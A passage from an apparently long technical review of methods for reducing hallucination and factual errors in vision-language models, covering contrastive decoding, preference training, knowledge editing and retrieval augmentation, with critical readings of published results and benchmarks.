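Yin and colleagues also tested the plausibility cut-off without any subtraction. In their example, a model asked about a mobile phone that isn't in the picture assigns a probability of 91.2 per cent to "no" and 8.8 per cent to "yes", so sampling would sometimes give the wrong answer. A cut-off of 9.12 per cent removes "yes", which makes sampling equivalent to greedy decoding. Across three models and three sets of GQA questions, the cut-off alone raised accuracy over ordinary sampling by an average of 1.4 points, and full visual contrastive decoding raised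 it by 2.0. The cut-off therefore explains about 70 per cent of the gain, so Yin and colleagues slightly overstate its effect when they say it accounts for nearly all of it.

Visual contrastive decoding also reduced LLaVA-1.5's general ability. Under greedy decoding, it lowered the model's scores on MME, a broad benchmark, by 6 per cent on the perception part and 16 per cent on the reasoning part. The method also requires running the model twice for every token.

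These controls show that a higher POPE score is poor evidence for the method, but they don't prove how the method works, since two procedures can reach the same score in different ways. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, investigated the mechanism in LLaVA-1.5 7B. They took the POPE questions that the model answered with "yes" and measured how much the subtraction changed the score for "yes" relative to "no". If the method worked as intended, it would lower this relative score for false answers and leave it unchanged for true ones. It raised both by similar amounts, 3.32 on average for absent objects and 3.60 for present ones. The relative score rose for 96.5 per cent of the false answers.

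They also replaced the subtraction with a single constant for all 9,000 questions. The best constant gave an accuracy of 86.86 per cent, better than greedy decoding (85.49) and all three contrastive methods they tested. The constant had an unfair advantage because they chose it using the test questions. But a constant contains no information about any picture, so it should have had difficulty matching a method that really used the picture. The internal analysis covers only "yes" answers, so it can't show whether the subtraction is good at correcting a wrong "no".

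Captions are a fairer test, since a model can't raise its score by answering "yes". Bendre and colleagues added two newer models for this test. The table gives the percentage of captions with at least one invented object (CHAIR_s). Self-introspective decoding is a later contrastive method that gets its second set of scores by keeping only the least important visual tokens, instead of adding noise to the image.

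| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on every model tested and required no extra computation. It is probably the first change to try for anyone who samples from a vision-language model and wants fewer invented objects.

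However, *Not Blind but Silenced* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later found that visual contrastive decoding produced slightly fewer flawed captions than greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5 (45.5 against 48.3 per cent). A difference this small could depend on the settings, which vary between the studies. The comparison also doesn't answer the objection about POPE, because it includes neither a forced "yes" nor a constant shift.

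### Over-trusted words and contrasted layers

*OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) changes decoding without using a second image. The researchers noticed that invented details often follow a token, such as a full stop, that receives unusually strong attention from all later tokens. They think such tokens serve as a summary of the text so far. A model that relies on this summary instead of the image might mention cars because it has just written "road".

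To measure this over-trust, they look at a window of recently generated tokens and calculate

φ = max over c of ∏ᵢ (50 · ω_{i,c})

where ω_{i,c} is the attention that token i pays to the earlier token c. The factor of 50 makes strong attention count as more than 1 and weak attention as less. If five tokens each give a full stop 4 per cent of their attention, the product is 2⁵ = 32. If they each give it 1 per cent, the product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The system subtracts φ from the scores of continuations that show the pattern. It keeps five partial answers in play, a procedure known as beam search, so it can drop one that has built up a large penalty. When the same token keeps coming out as the most over-trusted, the system goes back to that point and chooses a different next word.

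OPERA's results varied widely between models. For Shikra, the share of long captions with an invented object fell from 50.4 per cent with ordinary beam search to 36.2 per cent with OPERA. For LLaVA-1.5, the share with OPERA was 44.6 per cent, almost the same as with greedy decoding (45.0). LLaVA-1.5's F1 on POPE rose from 82.2 with greedy decoding to 85.4 with OPERA, but beam search without OPERA's penalty reached 84.9. Huang and colleagues also found that OPERA shortened the captions slightly, which they attribute to the captions containing fewer hallucinations.

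The explanation behind the penalty is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues support it by showing that captions contain more invented objects after more summary tokens have appeared. But summary tokens such as full stops accumulate as a caption gets longer, and Chen, Yang and colleagues found when testing detectors that models tend to invent objects late in their captions anyway. The penalty may therefore work partly by penalizing length.

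DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues published in 2023 for text models, is the only early method here that aims at factual recall. It compares the final layer's prediction with an earlier layer's and favours words whose probability has grown between the two, on the theory that later layers add factual knowledge. If "Beijing" rises from 40 per cent at the earlier layer to 50 per cent at the final one, while "Shenyang" rises from 2 to 20, DoLa would choose "Shenyang" because its probability grew tenfold and that of "Beijing" grew by only a quarter. The method works only if this growth reflects knowledge and not a bias from the later layers.

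Huang and colleagues tested DoLa on vision-language models, but they measured object hallucination rather than factual recall. DoLa did not help LLaVA-1.5, where 47.8 per cent of long captions contained an invented object, compared with 45.0 per cent under greedy decoding. VaLiD, a 2024 adaptation, applies contrastive decoding to the layers that process the image. This evidence does not establish whether contrasting layers helps a model recall facts about what it sees.

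### Newer methods that change internal values

Later methods tend to add information or act earlier in the process. *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a system that has the model draft a caption, compares the objects in it with those a separate detector finds, and then adjusts the scores using stored reference pictures. Such a system can correct a model that misreads the image because the detector adds evidence, but the detector's accuracy limits how well this works.

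A different approach is to change the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Increasing attention to part of the image, as Alzahrani and colleagues did, belongs to the same broad family, as does disabling the attention heads that copy false claims from a prompt. The method that Xiao and colleagues propose, called ACE, works on both hidden states and final scores. It pastes an unrelated object into the background, for example a fire engine into an underwater scene, and compares the image vectors before and after. Vectors that barely change form a "stable" version of the picture, which the system mixes into the middle layers. The final scores are

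s = s_original − λ · s_pasted + β · s_stable

where λ grows when the pasted object makes little difference to the model's predictions. The researchers treat this indifference as a sign that the model is ignoring the image. That is a questionable inference. If the next word describes a diver in the foreground, a fire engine in the background should make no difference to a model that sees perfectly well. The paper itself describes hallucinations in one place as sensitive to such changes and in another as insensitive to them.

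On the adversarial POPE questions, ACE raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 80.13 to 84.65 per cent. Assuming the usual even split of questions, the published accuracy and F1 imply that the share of absent objects the model wrongly affirmed fell from about 24 to 4 per cent, while the share of present objects it recognised fell from about 84 to 73 per cent. The model says "no" more often, the reverse of what Yin and colleagues criticised. This helps on adversarial questions but makes the model miss more objects that are present. For LLaVA-NeXT, the accuracy of 85.68 per cent and F1 of 82.89 are slightly outside what a single balanced set of questions allows, so the figures should be read with some caution.

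ACE also reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 48.3 to 40.4 per cent, more than the older methods did in the same test. The four models in these tests are all from 2024 or earlier, and researchers have been slow to test decoding methods on current models. Users of closed models usually can't apply these methods, which require access to the model's internal values or to its scores for every word.

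### Training on corrected answers

Further training changes the model's weights, so it adds no computation to each answer. A common approach is to train the model on pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. For RLHF-V, published in 2024, Yu and colleagues had people correct the hallucinated parts of answers. Each original answer and its correction form a pair that differs mostly in the errors, so the model gets a clear signal about what was wrong.

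Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a simple way to learn from such pairs. For an image v, a question x, a corrected answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

L = −log S( λ · [ log( π(y⁺|v,x) / π₀(y⁺|v,x) ) − log( π(y⁻|v,x) / π₀(y⁻|v,x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. S(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant λ, which most papers call β, controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy.

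At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. With λ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the corrected answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626. Halving the corrected answer's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth gives the same loss, because it depends only on the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios. The loss can therefore fall while the model becomes less likely to give the corrected answer.

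Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, compared several training methods on the same model with the same RLHF-V data. CHiP is a 2025 extension of DPO that uses preferences about images as well as text. INFUSE is their own method. These are results for descriptions in the AMBER benchmark:

| Version of LLaVA-1.6 7B | Mentioned objects that are invented | Annotated objects covered | Answers with a hallucination |
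|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.3% | 61.0% | 48.6% |
| DPO | 6.3% | 57.1% | 41.4% |
| CHiP | 3.9% | 55.4% | 25.7% |
| INFUSE | 3.1% | 68.1% | 24.3% |

DPO and CHiP both reduced hallucination, but models trained with them also left out more of what was in the pictures. CHiP lowered F1 on AMBER's questions about relations between objects from 69.6 to 62.0. On another benchmark, MMHal-Bench, however, DPO raised the share of hallucinated answers from 42.7 to 46.2 per cent.

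INFUSE avoids the loss of coverage. Its first stage makes 100 versions of each picture with random parts hidden and averages their vectors. It then trains the model to represent the full picture close to this average, so that small changes to the image have less effect. This stage also moves the representation of the model's own answers towards the corrected answers and away from the rejected ones. The second stage matches images with their texts and includes ordinary training on the corrected answers.

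The method also worked on Qwen3-VL 8B, a more recent model. Invented objects fell from 5.9 to 2.9 per cent of those mentioned, coverage rose from 62.3 to 67.4 per cent, and scores on two general benchmarks rose slightly. The cause of the improvement is less clear. In LLaVA-1.6, the stabilising stage reduced invented objects only from 8.3 to 6.8 per cent, and the second stage reduced them to 3.1 per cent. Ordinary training on the corrected answers may account for much of the effect, but Sarker and colleagues don't report results for that training alone.

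Unlike decoding, training can in principle teach a model new facts, and Liu, Jin and colleagues' fine-tuning on cultural questions may have done so. But preference data like RLHF-V's mostly correct errors about what is in the picture, and the benchmarks above mostly test for the same errors. A model could do well on all of them and still place Mukden Palace in Beijing. If annotators delete everything the photograph can't confirm, training might even teach the model to leave out true facts.

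### A reported gain that doesn't count as evidence

In *Grounded Visual Factualization*, Morbiato, Romano and Persona (2025) try to build facts about the image more directly into training. They attach short labels to each training question, such as one stating that the picture contains two apples. They also add questions with false premises for the model to correct, and a penalty for each answer that contradicts a label. They report that LLaVA-1.5 13B reached an accuracy of 0.336 on open questions about images with this method, compared with 0.296 with ordinary fine-tuning.

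That would be a modest gain, but there is good reason to doubt that anyone measured it. The introduction refers to "our fabricated experimental results", and the scores don't fit the test described. The test has 30 open questions for each of eight types of error, so every accuracy must be a multiple of 1/30. After rounding, all the scores for the two comparison models meet this condition, but four of the eight for the new method do not. Its score of 0.310 on questions about whether an object exists, for example, would mean 9.3 correct answers out of 30. The penalty is also a count of contradictions, which provides no gradient for training, and the paper doesn't explain how to get around this. The idea may still be worth testing.

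### Better eyes, better data or a larger language model?

Developers make some choices before they apply any of these remedies. In *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied which of those choices matter, using a benchmark of 512 question pairs. Each pair asks the same question about an original picture and an edited one, and the edit changes the right answer from "yes" to "no". As in HallusionBench, a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

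The edits come in two kinds. Some add or remove objects so that the scene goes against what usually appears together, and some make small visual changes that test whether a model confuses similar things. A further 100 questions have no definite answer, and a panel of language models scores how much uncertainty each reply expresses. These are some of the comparisons, with scores out of 100:

| Change | Unusual combinations | Similar objects | Uncertainty |
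|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6: language model from 7B to 13B | 61.0 → 62.4 | 71.8 → 71.8 | 56.6 → 60.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B: higher-resolution encoder | 33.7 → 34.9 | 44.6 → 47.7 | 12.4 → 11.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl: from pretraining only to full fine-tuning | 6.8 → 27.2 | 17.8 → 33.3 | 11.8 → 24.1 |
| LLaVA 7B: from version 1.5 to 1.6 | 34.9 → 61.0 | 47.7 → 71.8 | 11.8 → 56.7 |

He and colleagues conclude that a larger language model helps only a little, that better vision reduces confusion between similar objects, and that the best results come from improving vision together with alignment, which is the training that connects the image to the language model.

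The last row shows by far the largest gains but is the hardest to interpret. LLaVA-1.6 has both higher-resolution input and better instruction data than LLaVA-1.5, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The encoder comparison is easier to interpret, but its three-point gain on part of a set of 512 pairs amounts to only a few questions. The effect of model size is inconsistent. In the published scores, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version on both kinds of pair.

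Similar doubts apply to comparisons between leading models. GLM-4.5 answered 85.4 per cent of the pairs correctly, ahead of Qwen3-VL (77.7), GPT-5 (72.7) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (60.2). He and colleagues attribute its lead to a deeper network, more attention heads and a module for locating objects. But the models also differ in their training data and in many other ways, and no experiment isolated the effect of any of those features.

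Kamath and colleagues' work on more detailed captions supports the case for better data. The evidence on data quality in He and colleagues' study comes from comparing whole model families. MiniGPT-4, whose developers used carefully selected image descriptions, expressed uncertainty far more often than Qwen-VL but was much less accurate, getting 26.4 per cent of pairs correct compared with Qwen-VL's 58.0 per cent.

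The benchmark tests whether a model follows the image and admits uncertainty, but it can penalise correct factual knowledge. It gives "In which city was this photo taken?" as an example of a question without a definite answer. Admitting uncertainty is right for a photograph of an ordinary street. But the judges see only the reply and give no credit for definite answers to such questions, so a model that recognised Mukden Palace and correctly answered "Shenyang" would score zero.

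## Can facts be edited in or looked up instead?

If a model recognises Mukden Palace but places it in Beijing, retraining it on thousands of examples is a slow way to correct one mistake. Knowledge editing changes the stored fact directly. Retrieval augmentation gives the model a page or record to read along with the question, without changing the weights.

### Rewriting one matrix

Basu and colleagues built an editing method, MultEdit, on their finding that early MLP layers matter most for recall. It changes a single weight matrix W, the one that produces an MLP layer's output, in three steps:

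- Run the model on the photograph and the question, and record the vector k that enters W at the last word of the phrase referring to the picture, such as "building" in "this building".
- Search for an output vector z* that makes the correct answer as probable as possible.
- Change W so that k produces something close to z*, while keeping W close to its old value W₀.

The last step minimises

‖Wk − z*‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

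where λ sets how strongly the old weights resist the change. The solution needs no further training:

W = (λW₀ + z*kᵀ)(λI + kkᵀ)⁻¹

This is the same as W₀ + (z* − W₀k)kᵀ / (λ + k·k), which makes the side effects easier to see. For any other input q, the output of the matrix shifts by

(z* − W₀k) · (k·q) / (λ + k·k)

If k has length 1 and λ is 0.01, the value Basu and colleagues used, the edited question gets 99 per cent of the correction. An input with k·q = 0.5 gets about half of it, and an input at right angles to k gets none. The edit therefore also affects inputs similar to k, which is desirable when they reword the question but not when they ask about a different building.

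Basu and colleagues tried the method on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, mostly about well-known places, people and brands. Editing layer 2 worked best. The average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and it was 0.76 when they reworded the question. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5 per cent. For rare landmarks, the probability was 0.83 on the original questions and 0.79 on reworded ones, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.4 per cent.

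They didn't test the edits on other photographs of the same entity. Their unrelated questions came from OK-VQA and a set about film directors, so the small loss on those questions is little evidence of how the edits affect similar questions about other buildings. If the vector at "building" in layer 2 reflects the words more than the picture, an edit that makes the model answer "Seattle" for one building could make it give the same answer for many others.

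### Other pictures, other wordings, other facts

Benchmarks for editing usually check these points separately. In *MMKE-Bench*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that on a 2024 benchmark, simple fine-tuning of LLaVA scored 99.59 per cent on the edits themselves, 99.43 on rephrased questions and 95.48 on other images. Those scores do not measure damage to the model's other answers. In *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned LLaVA and got similar success rates, but the model's stability score was only 59.3 per cent for unrelated text questions and 24.3 per cent for images of similar-looking entities.

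A method can also score well on stability by failing to apply the edits. In tests by Du and colleagues, SERAC, which keeps edits in a separate memory, scored over 99 per cent for stability on LLaVA but 35.7 per cent on text questions about the edited entities. A method that changes only the connection between the vision encoder and the backbone, and so can't affect a question without an image, also scored 35.7 per cent on these questions. Even an unedited model gets some credit because the scores count individual tokens. SERAC seems to have left unrelated answers alone because it hardly applied the edits.

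Both of these benchmarks mostly teach models false facts, such as a wrong name for a face. Nikandrou and colleagues instead corrected real failures, using the dishes, instruments and festivals in CulturalBind that each model could not recognise. These are their results for 864 separate edits to Qwen3-VL 8B, in per cent:

| Method | Edited image | Rephrased question | Other images | Unrelated text | Unrelated images |
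|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 100.0 | 84.5 | 70.3 | 79.8 | 84.4 |
| MEND | 93.1 | 89.2 | 85.9 | 89.6 | 80.8 |
| WISE-T | 100.0 | 97.0 | 96.1 | 93.5 | 57.4 |
| IKE | 96.8 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 31.6 | 29.9 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 93.6 | 99.2 |

MEND uses a second network to predict the change to the weights. WISE-T keeps an edited copy of some weights and selects either the edited or the original version for each question. IKE puts examples of the edit in the prompt, but it also applies the correction to unrelated questions. GRACE applies a stored edit only when the input is nearly identical to the one originally edited, so the correction doesn't carry over to different photographs of the same subject. MEND has the best balance here, though it still changes about a fifth of the answers about unrelated images.

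An average over other images can hide a dependence on the background. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, corrected 500 mistakes about whether a pictured bird was a land bird or a water bird, then tested the edits on other photographs of the same species. These are the percentages of correct answers, where guessing would score 50:

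| Editor | All | Water bird, water behind | Water bird, land behind | Land bird, water behind | Land bird, land behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.2 | 60.9 | 80.6 | 98.5 | 94.3 |
| LiveEdit | 83.8 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 67.7 | 96.2 |
| VICE | 93.4 | 88.7 | 94.6 | 96.2 | 93.7 |

After editing with LiveEdit, which adjusts the model's internal values, the model often makes the expected mistake of classifying a land bird in front of water as a water bird. The fine-tuned model makes the reverse mistake and does worst on water birds on water. This is probably because the edits all came from pictures the model had misclassified. If many of those showed birds against a misleading background, fine-tuning could have trained the model to associate water with land birds.

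### A new name without new knowledge

Even an edit that passes these tests may teach the model only a name. A model that has learned to recognise the nadaswaram should also be able to look at one and say where people play it at weddings. Nikandrou and colleagues found that edited models answered only 8 to 28 per cent of such questions correctly. In a sample of 1,305 answers from three models, 98 wrong answers became right after editing and 75 right answers became wrong. Part of the reason is that models don't know some of the facts, since Qwen3-VL 8B scored only 39.3 on the same kind of question when it was given the name. The edits also mostly change the later layers, which may be too late for the earlier layers to retrieve the fact.

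Wu and colleagues also found that editing the name a model gives to a picture can have the side effect of linking the old and new names, instead of linking the picture to the new name. For example, a model edited to call a photograph of the Forbidden City "Mukden Palace" may give the same answer when asked in text alone for the Forbidden City's full name. Fine-tuning raised LLaVA's score for this confusion from 26.1 to 99.1 per cent. The unedited model probably scored above zero because the measure gives credit for partial matches.

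Editing earlier layers of the backbone lowered the confusion to 45.1 per cent and improved answers to questions about the new entity. Editing only the vision side left the confusion unchanged at 26.1 per cent, which was inevitable because text questions never pass through that side. The models were from 2023. The edits replaced identities they often already knew, so correcting a real mistake might cause less confusion.

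Edits also interfere with each other. Nikandrou and colleagues applied up to 250 in a row and found that performance had dropped sharply by the fiftieth. They report that the performance of last-layer fine-tuning fell to almost zero in both Qwen models at 250 edits, but their breakdown for the 4-billion-parameter version shows it still getting 54.4 per cent of the latest edits right and 19.2 per cent of the earliest. Either way, someone who needs to correct thousands of facts can't rely on these methods.

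VICE, the best editor in the bird test, avoids the problem by leaving the model unchanged. It stores each correction separately, with a written description of the relevant part of the picture. When a new question is similar enough to a stored one, VICE adds that correction to the prompt. The results depend heavily on the similarity threshold. On one benchmark, with a low threshold, the edits carried over to 98.4 per cent of other images, but only 75.0 per cent of answers to unrelated image questions stayed the same. With a high threshold, the edits carried over to only 65.3 per cent. The threshold Wang and colleagues chose gave about 97 per cent on both measures.

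### One photograph through a retrieval system

VICE looks up corrections that someone has already written. Retrieval augmentation applies the same idea to a whole encyclopedia. *ReAG* (Compagnoni, Morini and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, which outperformed earlier ones on both Encyclopedic VQA and InfoSeek. Suppose the system receives a photograph of a courtyard at Mukden Palace and the question "Which city is this place in?"

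A model that looks facts up first has to find the right page. An encoder turns the photograph into a vector and compares it with a vector for each page's main image, or for its title and summary. *UniHEAR* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two comparisons fail differently. Matching images favours things that look alike, so the Forbidden City might come first for a photograph of another building with similar roofs and walls. Matching the image to text tends to find the right category but can pick the wrong member, such as the wrong Chinese palace. Often only one of the two searches finds the correct page.

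*UniHEAR* therefore pools the results of both and uses their rankings to decide how much weight to give pictures and text when it reorders the pages. It put the correct entity first more often than the strongest earlier systems did, by 6.7 percentage points on Encyclopedic VQA and 1.2 on InfoSeek.

*ReAG* also searches a second time with only part of the picture. A detector looks for the subject of the question and crops the image around it, which helps if, for example, the question is about a palace that looks small behind a crowd of tourists. If the detector crops the image around the tourists instead, the second search adds irrelevant pages.

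The system then merges the results and keeps the passages from the highest-ranked pages. Keeping more pages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but also brings in more wrong ones. A second model, the critic, estimates whether each passage is relevant to the photograph and question. It could discard the sentence that names Shenyang, or keep one about the Qing court's move to Beijing.

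Finally, the answering model reads the surviving passages, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. Compagnoni and colleagues trained it with rewards for correct answers, but it can still choose the wrong city from a page that mentions two.

Mensink and colleagues measured how much search affects accuracy on Encyclopedic VQA. PaLI answered 13.0 per cent of the questions correctly without retrieval, while a prototype that had to find the page itself answered 48.8 per cent. Retrieval may not explain the whole gain, because the prototype used a different model to read the pages. Given the correct text, the prototype scored 87.0 per cent on questions that need only one page, so failing to find the right text lowered its accuracy by about 38 points.

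Scores from different retrieval systems can be hard to compare. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) notes that some image links in the Encyclopedic VQA test set have expired, so later studies may not use quite the same questions. *Learning to Search* (2026), which describes a system that can search several times, counts a retrieval as successful if the correct article appears at any turn. This is easier than ranking the article first, and the model may not use the article even when it is retrieved.

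### Deciding when to search

A fixed retrieval system searches for every question, even "What colour is the gate?" *MMSearch-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to search the live internet only when needed, over one or more turns. The model outperformed systems that always retrieve, with far fewer searches. Its training set mixed questions that required a search with questions that didn't, and the developers found this balance essential. Training only on questions that require a search would give a model no incentive to learn when to skip one.

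The weakness of lookup is that the model has to detect when it might be wrong. A model that misidentifies a building as the Forbidden City with high confidence may not look it up. If a model is as overconfident as Gemini 3 Pro was on WorldVQA, many of the errors that a search could fix might go unchecked.

Rewarding only the final answer can also reinforce a bad search. If the question asks which country a palace is in, a model that retrieves the page for the wrong Chinese palace still gets the full reward. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), a later search model, uses rewards for the search process, which could in principle penalise retrieving the wrong page.

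### Facts from linked records

Looked-up knowledge can also be short records, such as "this player was born in Leiden". *GraphSeer* (November 2026) links a photograph to an entity in a collection of such records and gives the model up to 12 facts about that entity. It leaves out any fact of the kind the question is about, so the model can't just copy the answer.

Such facts raised the accuracy of an untrained Qwen3.5 27B from 6 to 15 per cent on questions built from the YAGO collection, and from 11 to 22 per cent on questions from the Wikidata collection. They helped more than the entity's name did, even though the system sometimes linked the photograph to the wrong entity. A footballer's birthplace, for example, narrows down the likely clubs.

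The scores probably understate how often the model's answers were true. An answer counted only if it matched one the researchers had held out of the records, but a question such as "Who acted in this film?" has many true answers.

The complete system ranks the entities in the collection instead of writing an answer freely. For entities already in the records, it put a correct answer first for 33.9 per cent of the YAGO questions and 40.3 per cent of the Wikidata ones. It linked 61 to 71 per cent of the photographs in these two sets to the right entity. It linked only 38 per cent correctly in a third set, where the photographs came from other sources and varied more in angle and clutter.

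Giving the system perfect links improved the ranking score of its recall stage by at most 7 per cent, so the researchers conclude that most errors lie in recall. This result may underestimate the value of a correct link. They trained the system on links that were wrong about a third of the time so that it would learn when to disregard them, and it may therefore not make full use of links that are always right.

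### When the sources disagree

A wrong link can turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. In one of *GraphSeer*'s published examples, Qwen3.5 27B was given a picture from a film and correctly named Tinto Brass as the director. The full system linked the picture to a different film, the 1970 *Julius Caesar*, and answered Ken Russell. This is a single case, and the researchers don't report how often it happens.

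A simple calculation shows when the risk is worth taking. Let r be the chance of retrieving the right page, u the model's accuracy with the right page and v its accuracy with a wrong one. Then

accuracy with retrieval = r·u + (1 − r)·v

Suppose a system answers 90 per cent of questions correctly when it retrieves the right page and 20 per cent when it retrieves the wrong one. If it finds the right page half the time, its accuracy is 55 per cent. That is a large improvement for obscure temples, where the model alone might get 15 per cent right, but it is a decline for famous buildings if the model alone gets 60 per cent right. For those, retrieval helps only if the system finds the right page more than (60 − 20) / (90 − 20), or about 57 per cent, of the time. It probably finds the right page more often for famous buildings, because encoders recognise them more easily.

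How low v falls depends on how readily the model follows the text over what it learned in training. In Paraselli and colleagues' experiment with false statements, Gemma 3 12B usually followed the text when the question named the building, but not when the question showed a picture of it. If they are right that the model connects pictures with text too late, the delay keeps it from following a false page but might also keep it from using a correct one.

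Text can also compete with the image. In Li and colleagues' study, models' answers reflected an unusual fact more often when a sentence stated it than when a picture showed it. For a question about the five-legged dog, an accurate encyclopedia page that describes dogs as four-legged could therefore make the error more likely. A system should rely on the page for a palace's location and on the picture for the number of legs this dog has, but ranking passages only by relevance gives it no rule for telling these cases apart.

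Retrieval makes an answer easier to check, because the system can show the page it used. But if the system mistakenly retrieves the page for the Forbidden City, that page will support "in Beijing". A reader or program that only compares the answer with the page will miss the error. Someone also has to check that the page is about the building in the photograph.
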